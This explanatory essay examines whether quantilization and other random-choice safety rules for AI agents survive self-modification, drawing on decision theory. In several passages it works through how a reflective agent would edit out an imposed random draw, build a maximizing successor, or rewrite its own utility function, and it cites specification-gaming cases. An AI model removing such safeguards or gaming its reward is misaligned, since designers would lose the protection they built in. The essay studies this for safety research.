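# Whether Random Choice Among Acceptable Options Survives Reflection and Self-Modification

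## Choosing at random among acceptable options, and what it means for the rule to be stable

Random choice among acceptable options is a decision rule for artificial agents. An agent that follows it identifies the options that are good enough and picks one at random, instead of searching for the single best plan. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, and draws on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and values. The rule is attractive for safety because no single flawed plan is certain to be carried out. But it may not last, because an agent able to rewrite its own program could find that choosing at random gives worse results by the agent's own measure, and remove the randomness.

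### Why a designer would want a draw

The usual model of a rational agent is the maximizer, which takes an option with the highest expected utility. The agent's utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each outcome is. Whoever writes the utility function will probably leave something out. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) identifies one source of this problem as "specification uncertainty", which means that people could in principle spell out their preferences in full but, with little time to do it, don't know which specification is right. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the theory of alignment, gives an example of an incomplete utility function. An agent has the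 task of winning money on the stock market, and its utility function counts the winnings but not the harm if its trades crash the market.

Smaller failures of this kind are common in practice. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several. A program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners maximized its score by going in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without completing the race. Simulated creatures meant to evolve walking grew large legs and fell over, which counted as speed.

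Selecting for high reward makes such errors worse than chance alone would. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a weighted mix of an output's true acceptability and a spurious feature that happened to earn reward in the training data. Optimizing strongly for this reward moves the system toward outputs that score high on the mix but may not be high in acceptability. In a small example from the paper, training on human preferences lowers the true rate of acceptable outputs, even though the reward seemed predictive beforehand.

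A maximizer applies this pressure as strongly as possible. If a scoring mistake puts an option at the top of the ranking, the maximizer chooses it with certainty, while an agent that draws evenly from the top ten chooses it one time in ten. Drawing at random limits the probability of choosing any one misscored option, but it doesn't detect or correct the mistake.

Adding a bonus to the score for options that a human would be likely to choose may not give the same protection. In a companion essay, *When to use quantilization*, Carey points out that agents which maximize such a mixed score also tend to settle on one fixed action. If that action causes the unrecorded harm, the bonus has not helped.

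### Satisficers and quantilizers

The economist Herbert Simon used the term satisficing for settling for good enough, an idea older than AI alignment. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a person who stops searching for an apartment once they find one that is good enough. Satisficing targets a range of outcomes rather than a single point. In the literature on artificial agents, a satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. An agent's acceptable set is the set of options that meet its standard, which may be a utility threshold or a top fraction of some ranking.

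Capping the utility function is not enough to produce this behavior, as an example in Arbital's *Mild optimization* shows. (Arbital was an online encyclopedia, and the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI.) In the example, an AI has a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A maximizer will keep using resources to make a pink car more certain, even after a car is pink, because a 0.9999 chance beats a 0.999 chance. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 can stop, but it can also carry on, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success meets the threshold too. Satisficing also leaves open how the agent picks among acceptable options, so it might take the first one it finds, the highest-scoring one, or a random one.

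Some designs choose at random among the acceptable options. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that observes false rewards in some states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks uniformly at random from those whose observed reward is at or above a threshold, goes there and stays. When high-reward states far outnumber corrupt ones, the state it picks is probably not corrupt.

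That agent is a variant of the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI introduced in 2015. A quantilizer needs a base distribution over options that the designer considers fairly safe on average. One example is the distribution of things a human would do in the same position, each weighted by how likely the human is to do it. The quantilizer ranks the options by expected utility and draws from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution. This fraction is called its leniency, and a smaller *q* means harder optimization. If *D(a)* is the base probability of an option *a*, the quantilizer takes *a* with probability *D(a)/q* when *a* lies wholly inside the top fraction, and with probability zero when it lies wholly outside. An option that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability. No option's probability can therefore exceed 1/*q* times its base probability.

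At *q* = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks toward 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to options that have some probability under the base distribution. The reference page *Quantilization* on the discussion forum LessWrong describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something an engineer could build.

### A hundred plans

Suppose an agent has 100 plans to choose from. Plan 1 has utility 1, plan 2 has utility 2, and so on up to plan 100. The base distribution gives every plan the same probability, 1/100. A maximizer takes plan 100. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 keeps the top tenth of the distribution, plans 91 to 100, and takes each of them with probability (1/100)/0.1 = 1/10. Its expected utility is

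(91 + 92 + … + 100) / 10 = 95.5,

which is 4.5 less than the maximizer gets. With *q* = 0.5 the agent would draw from the upper half and expect 75.5. With *q* = 1 it would draw from all the plans and expect 50.5, and with *q* = 0.01 only plan 100 would remain.

A satisficer with a threshold of 91 has the same ten plans in its acceptable set, but it behaves less predictably than the quantilizer. It may choose plan 100 every time. It may also accept a gamble with a 10/11 chance of plan 100 and a 1/11 chance of plan 1, which has an expected utility of exactly 91. Arbital's *Other-izing* raises this as an objection to satisficing in general, since an agent that accepts such a gamble gives up utility and gets nothing in return.

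The utility function leaves something out, however. A hidden cost is harm that an option does and the agent's utility function does not record. In the example, hidden costs are never negative and average at most 0.5 over the 100 plans, so they total at most 50. Nobody knows where they lie. If every plan carries half a unit, the maximizer loses almost nothing by ignoring them. But all 50 units may sit on plan 100. The maximizer then incurs the whole cost every time and ends with 50 where its utility function records 100, while the quantilizer runs into the cost in one draw out of ten. (Taylor proved a general limit of this kind: a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution.)

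This protection lowers expected utility by 4.5 units. The agent's utility function includes all of that loss and, by definition, none of the harm avoided. An agent that judges its own lottery by that function alone therefore sees only a loss, and this is the source of most of the doubt about whether the rule can last.

### Consistent rules and stable rules

Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes its own code and therefore how it will choose later. In the example, the quantilizer might replace "draw from plans 91 to 100" with "take plan 100" before it draws. A successor is any agent that the first agent builds, delegates to or turns itself into. The rewritten quantilizer is a successor, and so is a separate program that the quantilizer starts on another machine.

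*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats both cases in one framework. It divides an agent's life into agent-moments, each of which makes a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another when it does not prefer to modify it, given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles" when an agent with them is not motivated to change them over time. Whether a set of properties tiles always depends on which modifications are available. A quantilizer that can only change *q* from 0.1 to 0.2 faces a much weaker test than one that can install any program.

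Stability matters even if designers never intend to let an agent edit itself. In *seeking collaborators*, a call for help with research on tiling, Demski argues that people are in effect fighting any system that would remove its safety constraints given the chance, because they have to make sure it never gets one. It is less clear how soon stability will matter. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) treats it as an open question whether alignment must survive an AI's own reflection before people can safely hand it useful intellectual work.

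The rest of the subject relies on Yudkowsky's distinction between reflectively consistent and reflectively stable rules. A rule is reflectively consistent if its holder approves of keeping it, though the holder may also approve of other rules. A rule is reflectively stable if its holder approves only of versions of itself and successors that also follow the rule. Here, an agent approves of a change when the change passes the same test the agent applies to any other action.

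Arbital's *Reflective stability* illustrates the difference with two agents, a satisficer and a paperclip maximizer. In the hundred-plan example, a satisficer with a threshold of 91 can approve a successor with the same rule, since that successor will reach 91, so its rule is consistent. But the rule is not stable, because the satisficer can equally approve a maximizer, which will reach 100 and so also clear the threshold. (Stuart Armstrong has argued for something stronger, that a satisficer would want to become a maximizer.) The paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical AI that values only the number of paperclips. It refuses to become a version of itself that values staples, because that version would make fewer paperclips, and it refuses every other change of goal for the same reason.

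Some rules fail even the weaker test. Demski and colleagues note that causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they cause, is one of them. In Newcomb's Problem, a reliable predictor has already put money in a box or left it empty, depending on the choice it foresaw. An agent that follows causal decision theory would do better to install a different theory if it had the chance before the prediction.

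An agent can be stable in one respect and not in another. The paperclip maximizer is stable in its goal, but this doesn't show whether it would keep a lottery built into it. Replacing "draw from plans 91 to 100" with "take plan 100" removes the draw and leaves all the utilities unchanged. An agent committed to its utility function may be more willing to make that edit, because the edit serves its goal. Showing that an agent will keep its values is therefore no evidence that it will keep a random rule, and may be evidence that it won't.

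A rule can be stable without being good, and its stability is worth having only if the rule is good. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, Arbital, 2016) gives the example of Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he foresees the killings and rates them low. A paperclip maximizer refuses to change its goal on the same grounds. An AI that has trouble with general relativity will probably overcome it as it improves itself, but an AI that wants paperclips will go on wanting them. Likewise, a stable quantilizer with a badly chosen base distribution would keep drawing from bad options, and becoming more capable would not by itself give it a reason to stop.

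### Three questions about keeping the rule

"Keeping" a random rule can mean several things, and an agent may keep the rule in one sense while dropping it in another.

Stability can mean that the agent wants to keep the rule. Before any draw, the agent could leave the lottery in its program or replace it with a fixed choice. In the example, it compares a lottery worth 95.5 with a certain 100. Whether that comparison settles the choice depends on whether the agent judges the change by its utility function, a threshold, or some wider standard that allows for drawbacks the function misses.

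Stability can also mean that the agent obeys a draw after seeing the result. Suppose the lottery selects plan 91 while plan 100, worth 9 units more, is still available. Even if the agent had good reason to hold the lottery, it must now choose between two definite plans, and that reason may no longer apply. Conversely, a simple machine may always carry out its draw but do nothing to resist a rewrite before the next one.

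Finally, stability can mean that the agent's successors inherit the rule. A rewritten self is one kind of successor, so this overlaps with wanting to keep the rule, but an agent that wants to keep the rule may still delegate to one that doesn't follow it. For example, a quantilizer might leave its own code alone and carry out a randomly chosen plan to build a helper that maximizes. Arbital compares this to a clever person who gets lazy and starts building an AI to do the work, which takes only a bounded amount of effort. Maximizing can also return within the agent's own reasoning. At many steps, taking the highest-ranked candidate would be just as easy as taking a random good one, so the agent could start maximizing at any of them while its official rule stays the same.

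## Why an expected-utility agent gains nothing by randomizing

When the quantilizer compares its lottery, worth 95.5, with a certain 100, the certain option wins. No other lottery over the hundred plans could beat it either, because expected utility is an average, and an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it.

### No lottery beats its best member

Suppose a lottery selects option *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and that option has expected utility *uᵢ*. The expected utility of the lottery is

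*p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ*.

Let *m* be the highest expected utility among all the options open to the agent. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery falls short of *m* by

*p₁(m − u₁) + p₂(m − u₂) + … + pₙ(m − uₙ)*.

No term in this sum can be negative, so no lottery is worth more than *m*. The sum is zero only if every option with positive probability has utility *m*. A lottery is therefore optimal exactly when every option it might select is optimal.

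*Infrafunctions Proofs*, an online collection of proofs, proves this result as Proposition 1, for both finite and infinite sets of options. If a lottery puts some probability on an option when a better one exists, moving that probability to the better option raises the expected utility, so the lottery was not optimal. Conversely, a lottery confined to the best options has the highest expected utility available, so it is optimal.

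An expected-utility agent gains nothing by randomizing even when it is uncertain about the world. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, considers a driver who reaches a stop sign at an empty intersection and wonders whether a patrol officer is watching. Suppose the chance of an officer is 0.1, a ticket would reduce the driver's utility by 20 and stopping would reduce it by 1.1. The expected loss is then 2 for driving through, 1.1 for stopping and 1.55 for letting a fair coin decide. The coin is worse than stopping because it gives the driver the worse option half the time. Expected utility never values a mixture above its best component, so, as Icard points out, anyone who wants to show that randomizing is strictly better has to value lotteries in some other way.

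Part of the result still holds when several utility functions count at once. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is at least as good by every utility function and better by at least one. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) proves that a Pareto-optimal lottery can select only Pareto-optimal options. However, a lottery over Pareto-optimal options may not itself be Pareto optimal. For example, if three options score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2) under two utility functions, all three are Pareto optimal, but an even draw between the first two has expected scores of (1.5, 1.5), which is worse than the third option on both counts.

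### What the agent gains by removing the draw

In the hundred-plan example, the quantilizer's lottery has an expected utility 4.5 units lower than plan 100's, so the agent would gain that much by choosing plan 100 instead of drawing at random.

The agent can remove the randomization gradually. If it only drops plan 91, the other nine plans average 96, a gain of half a unit. Dropping plan 92 gains another half. Each such edit raises the agent's expected utility, so the incentive remains until only plan 100 is left, after nine edits. A designer who narrows the lottery makes the incentive smaller but also gives up some of the protection the lottery was meant to provide.

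The agent might not rewrite itself, at least for a while, if editing reduced its utility. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) develop a version of game theory in which computation can reduce a player's utility, and they note that a player may reasonably keep a slightly inferior strategy when switching would lose more than it gains. If a rewrite lost the quantilizer 10 units, avoiding a single draw would not justify it. But the agent loses the 10 units only once and gains 4.5 at every later decision of the same kind, so its total gain exceeds the loss by the third decision.

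### Exact ties

If plans 91 to 100 are all worth exactly 100, the draw doesn't lower the agent's expected utility, so the agent has no reason to remove it or to keep it.

Zollman (2020) makes this point in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* with a traveler choosing between two flights who has a drawer full of coins with different biases. If she is indifferent between the flights, she is also indifferent between choosing one outright and flipping any coin in the drawer. She may flip a coin, but rationality never requires it, and a fair coin is no better than one that lands heads 99 times in 100. So if a designer wants the probability spread evenly over the acceptable set, the agent's utility function gives the agent no reason to do this, even when the options are perfectly tied.

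Philosophers disagree about how often ties occur. Zollman quotes Montaigne, who thought that some difference, however slight, always tips the choice, and notes that Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser reject this view. A designer can't reliably create ties by having the utility function count everything from 91 upward as 91. As Arbital's pink-car example shows, plans that reach the cap with slightly different probabilities have slightly different expected utilities, so the agent still has a best option.

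Even a real tie disappears if randomizing carries a penalty. Halpern and Pass show this with rock-paper-scissors. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player gains by leaving) has both players choosing evenly at random. They then subtract 1 from a player's payoff for a fixed strategy and 2 for a random one. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed strategy has at least as high an expected payoff as any random one before the penalties, so it has a higher one after them. Neither player will randomize, and since the game has no equilibrium in fixed strategies, it now has none at all. The same holds for penalties of any size, as long as the three fixed strategies have the same penalty and randomizing has a larger one.

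The same reasoning applies to the ten tied plans. If running a random number generator lowers utility by 0.001, the lottery is worth 99.999, while each plan taken outright is worth 100. In practice, drawing at random usually does lower utility at least slightly. Halpern and Pass observe that a program tossing fair coins can't produce a probability of exactly 1/3 within a fixed number of tosses, because every probability it can produce is a whole number divided by a power of 2. The same is true of 1/10, the probability each plan would have in an even draw.

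Limits on time and effort can also favor randomness. Halpern and Pass give the example of testing whether a large number is prime, where a randomized algorithm may finish within a time limit that every deterministic one exceeds. Icard quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held more generally that for any randomized method, some nonrandomized one does better with the same data but takes more thought. If working out which of plans 91 to 100 is best would reduce the agent's utility by more than 4.5 units, a random pick from the ten is better than the search. This is weak support for randomizing as a safety measure, though, because the agent could save the same effort by taking the first acceptable plan it finds, and the saving shrinks as computation takes fewer resources or the agent gets faster.

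### From no gain to a motive for self-modification

A loss of 4.5 units gives the agent a motive to rewrite itself only if it recognizes that the rewrite would avoid the loss. Whether it does depends on how it evaluates its own future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this formally.

At each time step in their model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of actions and observations. If the agent chooses its current policy again, it leaves itself unmodified. In a variant, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. The model deliberately overstates the agent's powers by allowing any modification at any time without penalty. Each step yields a utility between 0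 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a unit of utility one step later counts as γ now.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by the value functions they maximize.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its future acts to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its current policy | Seeks it |
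| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent does best by installing a utility function that gives everything the top score. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever, and after that it has no reason to play well. An ignorant agent doesn't foresee that a new policy will change its behavior, so it may or may not modify itself, and can damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees the change and judges it by its current goals. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. This holds however the agent breaks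 ties, but only for histories that its own actions lead to.

This theorem offers no reassurance about a random rule. It protects the agent's utility function and its optimal behavior, and choosing randomly among unequal options is not optimal. Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to such a choice, because it assumes an optimal starting policy and its model includes only deterministic policies.

The model's theorems therefore don't cover a random step that designers impose on a maximizer, but we can infer from the model what would happen to it. Suppose a realistic agent faces the same hundred plans at every step, with utilities rescaled to run evenly from 0.01 to 1. The designers make it draw its action at random from plans 91 to 100 but let it choose its next policy by maximizing. If it keeps the draw, it expects 0.955 at each later step. If it switches to a policy of always taking plan 100,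 it expects 1. With γ = 0.9, the later steps have a combined weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so switching gains 9 × 0.045 = 0.405, and the agent gives up no utility by doing it. The agent would therefore draw at random in the first step and take plan 100 in every later one.

The other two agents would treat the draw differently. The ignorant agent would see no value in the edit, because it expects to keep drawing no matter what it installs. The draw might survive, but only because the agent misunderstands what the edit does. A hedonistic agent that can change its utility function has a quicker remedy, which is to give plan 91 the same score as plan 100. It then has no reason to remove the draw or to avoid the worst of the hundred plans.

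Everitt and colleagues nearly draw the same inference when they discuss exploration. Designers sometimes make a learning agent act at random now and then, or act on a randomly drawn hypothesis, so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong picture of its environment. Such schemes usually lower expected utility, and Everitt and colleagues warn that realistic agents may modify themselves to stop exploring.

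A designer might respond by adding a penalty for self-modification to the utility function. Everitt and colleagues mention this as an easy way to prevent dangerous changes, but point out that some changes are useful, such as one that speeds up computation without changing behavior. Writing a utility function that permits only those changes may be hard. A penalty for editing one's own code would also not stop the agent from building a separate maximizer.

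Another response is to have the agent choose its modifications at random too, so it no longer always picks the best one. This gives up the guarantee that Everitt and colleagues proved. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents whose choices can fall short of the best by up to some small amount ε. In the worst case, such an agent has lost ε/γ^(*t*−1) in value through self-modification by step *t*, up to a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ), the most it could lose. The loss grows because discounting makes distant harm look small, so an edit that seems nearly optimal now can be very harmful when its effects arrive. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound grows tenfold about every 22 steps and reaches the ceiling of 10 after about 66.

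Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that have slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discount rates but always choose the option they judge best. Their figures for agents that choose imperfectly are worst cases, and they note that not every such agent will do this badly, but they still find the long-term prospect worrying. A realistic agent will remove the random step unless the designer extends it to the agent's choice of modifications, in which case the agent may keep it but may also drift into a policy that nobody wanted, including the agent at the start.

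### What the argument assumes

The case against randomizing depends on five premises:

- Utility attaches to outcomes and not to lotteries, so the agent sets no value on the draw itself.
- The agent's beliefs are single probabilities. It gives a flight delay a 20% chance, say, and not a chance somewhere between 20% and 70%.
- Nobody reacts to the rule. An opponent who can predict a fixed choice may make that choice worse.
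- The agent's memory is intact, so it never needs a coin to stand in for a record of what it has already done.
- The agent judges its rule by the same utility function that it uses to rank its options.

Without the first premise, an agent can value a coin flip between two tied options less than either option. Doody, in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*, examines risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that lets an agent care about how a gamble's outcomes are distributed. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Doody uses the square of the probability, which makes the agent cautious. One bet pays 4 with probability 1/4 and 2 otherwise, so the agent values it at 2 + (1/4)² × 2 = 2.125. Another pays 3 with probability 3/4 and 1 otherwise, so its value is 1 + (3/4)² × 2, which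 is also 2.125. An expected-utility agent values both bets, and a coin flip between them, at 2.5. The cautious agent values the coin flip at only 2.03125, so it should pick one of the bets instead.

Other departures from expected utility could make a mixture more attractive than its components, but even people may not often have such preferences. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, notes that experimental subjects often choose mixtures, although an expected-utility agent would never strictly prefer a mixture to all of its components. In Adeney's own experiment, fewer than 15% of observations were consistent with convex preferences, the kind that can rank a mixture above both of its components.

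Hidden drawbacks cast doubt on the fifth premise, because the utility function doesn't record them. Knowing that they might exist can change which plan the agent takes, but it doesn't make the agent keep the random draw, as long as its doubt comes as a single set of probabilities. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that plan 100 has a hidden drawback that lowers its value by 50 units. Plan 100 is then worth 95 to it, so it takes plan 99 every time. If it instead thinks the drawback is equally likely to affect any one of the hundred plans, the expected value of every plan falls by half a unit and plan 100 is still the best.

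Proposition 1 is correct, but it covers only agents with a single utility function, and a capable agent need not have one. An agent that is unsure which of many utility functions is correct, and plans for the worst of them, can strictly prefer a lottery to every option in it. The essay that *Infrafunctions Proofs* accompanies opens with a broader conclusion from Proposition 1, that every alignment scheme relying on an agent to behave randomly or sample from a distribution must fail because the agent will remove the randomness as it becomes smarter. The essay limits this claim to anything that deserves to be called an agent, meaning something that has an implicit utility function and acts to achieve it. It then immediately retracts the claim and spends the rest of its length explaining why it is false.

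## When a random choice is strictly better: predictors and forgetting

The argument against randomizing assumes that nobody reacts to the agent's rule and that the agent remembers what it has done. If either assumption fails, an ordinary expected-utility agent can do strictly better with a random rule than with any fixed one.

### An opponent who can predict the agent

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal it. One player wins a point from the other if the pennies match and loses a point if they don't. Suppose the agent wants a match, and the opponent can predict what any deterministic rule will do. If the agent follows such a rule, the opponent always shows the opposite side and the agent loses a point every round. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin that the opponent can't predict, the pennies match half the time and the agent breaks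 even on average.

A biased coin falls in between. If the agent shows heads 60% of the time and the opponent knows this, the opponent always shows tails, the pennies match 40% of the time, and the agent loses 0.2 points per round on average. In general, an agent that shows heads with probability *p* expects −|2*p* − 1| points per round, which is highest at *p* = 1/2. The proof that no lottery beats its best member doesn't apply here, because it holds the value of each option fixed while the probabilities vary, whereas changing the probabilities in this game changes what the opponent does.

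An agent that replaced its coin with a fixed rule would therefore expect to lose. Anyone with the source code of its deterministic successor can run a copy, see its next move and choose the reply that is worst for it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, add that a predictor could in principle do the same to any physical agent that chooses deterministically, by emulating it atom by atom. Much cruder prediction can be enough. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

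### A reason to randomize but not to obey the coin

Once the opponent's move is fixed, the agent no longer has a reason to randomize. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, both players toss fair coins. Against a fair coin, every choice scores zero on average, so the agent's options are exactly tied. Icard notes that if the agent believes the opponent's play differs even slightly from a fair coin, the equilibrium mixture is generally worse than some fixed choice. For example, if the opponent shows heads with probability 0.51, always showing heads gains an average of 0.02 points per round.

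*Comments on McClennen* calls this kind of strategy only weakly self-ratifying, because an agent who adopts it will judge every other mixture equally good. The essay adds that the problem arises whenever an agent's choice of strategy is evidence about something its actions can't affect, even without rational opponents.

The agent therefore has a reason to be a randomizer when the opponent makes the prediction, but no reason to follow the result of a particular toss. If the coin lands tails and the opponent's penny is already on the table, showing heads is worth just as much as showing tails. The agent can't make a habit of this, though, because the opponent predicts the whole procedure and would expect heads from an agent that shows heads however the coin lands.

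A small risk of exposure can turn this indifference into a strict preference. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* studies two-person games in which each player thinks the opponent may find out their mixed strategy (the probabilities they use). It shows that these games generally have equilibria, close to the original ones, in which almost every type of player strictly prefers what they are doing. In matching pennies, suppose the opponent has a 1% chance of finding out the agent's probabilities and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Always showing heads is then worth −0.01, the 60% rule is worth −0.002 and the fair coin is worth 0. The agent strictly prefers the fair coin, but the preference is small when the risk is small, and it is still about which rule to hold, not whether to obey a toss.

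### Committing to a visible lottery

Sometimes an agent gains by showing its lottery to the other player. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees the commitment before responding. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses the following game, with the leader's payoff first in each cell.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
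| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader does better with Up whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader makes a binding commitment to Down, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 2. The leader does even better by committing to play Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. The follower still prefers Right, because its expected payoff is 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, and the leader's expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probabilities approach an even split, the leader's expected payoff approaches 2.5.

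For this to work, the follower must see the probabilities but not the result. Conitzer points out that committing to a mixture is different from picking a fixed option at random and committing to that. In the second case, the follower sees the result and responds to it, so the leader can't expect more than 2.

The leader also has a stronger temptation to cheat than the player in matching pennies, who neither gains nor loses by ignoring the toss. If the draw selects Down, switching to Up gives the leader one more unit whatever the follower does. A follower who expects the leader to switch will play Left, so the lottery is worth 2.49 only if something binds the leader to it. An agent in this position would want to modify itself so that it can't disobey the draw, and to have the follower see that it had done so.

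Security agencies use this model to plan patrols and checks that an attacker may observe in advance. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, list systems for Los Angeles airport, air marshals and the US Coast Guard. They also prove that in almost all games, the best commitment is either a fixed option or a lottery to which the follower has another reply that is just as good for the follower but worse for the leader. They call such a lottery "unstable" because of that other reply, not because the leader would rewrite the lottery.

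In Conitzer's game, an even split makes the follower indifferent between Left and Right, and if the follower plays Left, the leader gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. Moving back to 49% and 51% helps only if the follower is careful, because Right is then better for the follower by just 0.02. If the follower carelessly plays Left anyway, the leader gets 0.49. This problem doesn't arise in games like matching pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

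### Death in Damascus

Philosophers have tested decision theories on stories in which a predictor has already acted. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, a traveler can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death has predicted the traveler's choice and is waiting in the city it predicted. Deciding to stay is evidence that Death is in Damascus, which makes Aleppo look better, and deciding to go has the opposite effect.

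Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds a merchant who will toss a coin for the traveler for a small fee. Death can't foresee how the coin will land, so the toss raises the chance of survival from almost nothing to a half. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* sets the value of survival at 10, death at 0 and the fee at Δ. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about the world. It values the coin toss at 5 − Δ and the other two options at about 0, so it pays for the toss.

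An agent that follows causal decision theory never pays for the coin. Let *x* be the traveler's probability that Death is in Aleppo. Causally, going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − *x*), staying is worth 10*x* and the coin is worth 5 − Δ. The first two values average 5, so at least one of them is higher than the coin's.

Ahmed considers this a counterexample to causal decision theory. A reply also titled *Dicing with death* argues that it ignores how the traveler's beliefs change during deliberation. Leaning toward one city makes Death more likely to be there, so the traveler ends up evenly undecided. Something other than deliberation must then settle the choice, which for the traveler works like a free coin toss. If Death can't foresee the result, the undecided traveler expects 5 and does better than one who pays the fee. If Death can foresee it but not the merchant's coin, no choice and no state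 of indecision is stable by causal standards. The reply admits this is "a little awkward".

Other defenders disagree about how serious the problem is. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* also models deliberation as a process and concludes that Death in Damascus and similar cases pose no problem for the theory. Lu questions the story itself, arguing that such accurate foresight is hard to reconcile with a coin that Death can't predict. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, uses risk aversion to answer some similar cases but concedes that it doesn't answer Ahmed's.

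Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a way to profit from such agents. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing the money, so buying loses 25 cents on average. A causal agent buys anyway. The seller can't have predicted that the buyer would take both boxes, so at least one box is full. The agent must therefore think one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to be full, and expects to make at least 50 cents by buying it.

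The seller can do this with accuracy only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. The buyer values at least one box at $1.05 or more, so he pays $1 for it. The seller pays out 94.5 cents on average.

In the original offer, a buyer who picks a box with an unpredictable coin gains at least 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a causal agent facing the boxes never strictly prefers the coin, and one that breaks ties alphabetically will keep losing. If the same agent installed a coin toss before the seller made her prediction, it would expect to gain 50 cents instead of losing 25. But the coin doesn't help if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss. Anyone who then buys at random loses the whole dollar and would do better to buy nothing.

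Oesterheld and Conitzer also construct a case in which a causal buyer is sure to lose money. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A causal buyer who expects to lose 25 cents on Tuesday accepts, although refusing both offers would lose nothing. Schwarz replies in *More troublesome sequential choices* that a causal agent should judge options by its beliefs at the time of choice, and so remain undecided on Tuesday. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent profits and should not pay on Monday. If she can, no choice is stable, and Schwarz suggests that the norms of rationality may then not settle what the agent should do.

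Comparisons of winnings may not settle which theory is right. Weatherson (2024) points out in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any two theories, there are cases where one does better on average, and describes a case where evidential agents predictably do worse than causal ones. Soares and Levinstein (2017) reject both evidential and causal decision theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They favor functional decision theory, under which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results. Since a prediction depends on the procedure, such an agent can have a direct reason to use a procedure that tosses a coin.

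### Unpredictability without chance

None of these cases requires a fundamentally random physical process. Zollman defines a mixed strategy by the agent's uncertainty about its own act, which could come from a coin or from a friend who makes the choice. When the agent faces a predictor, the predictor must be uncertain about the act too.

A pseudo-random generator can produce this uncertainty. It is a deterministic program that turns a short starting number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose an agent uses one to choose its moves in matching pennies, and the generator's code is public but the seed is secret. The opponent can work out the agent's next move for every possible seed. But if the seeds that fit the evidence are equally likely and half of them give heads, any guess is right half the time. The agent breaks even, as it would with a coin, although its code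 and memory fully determine every move.

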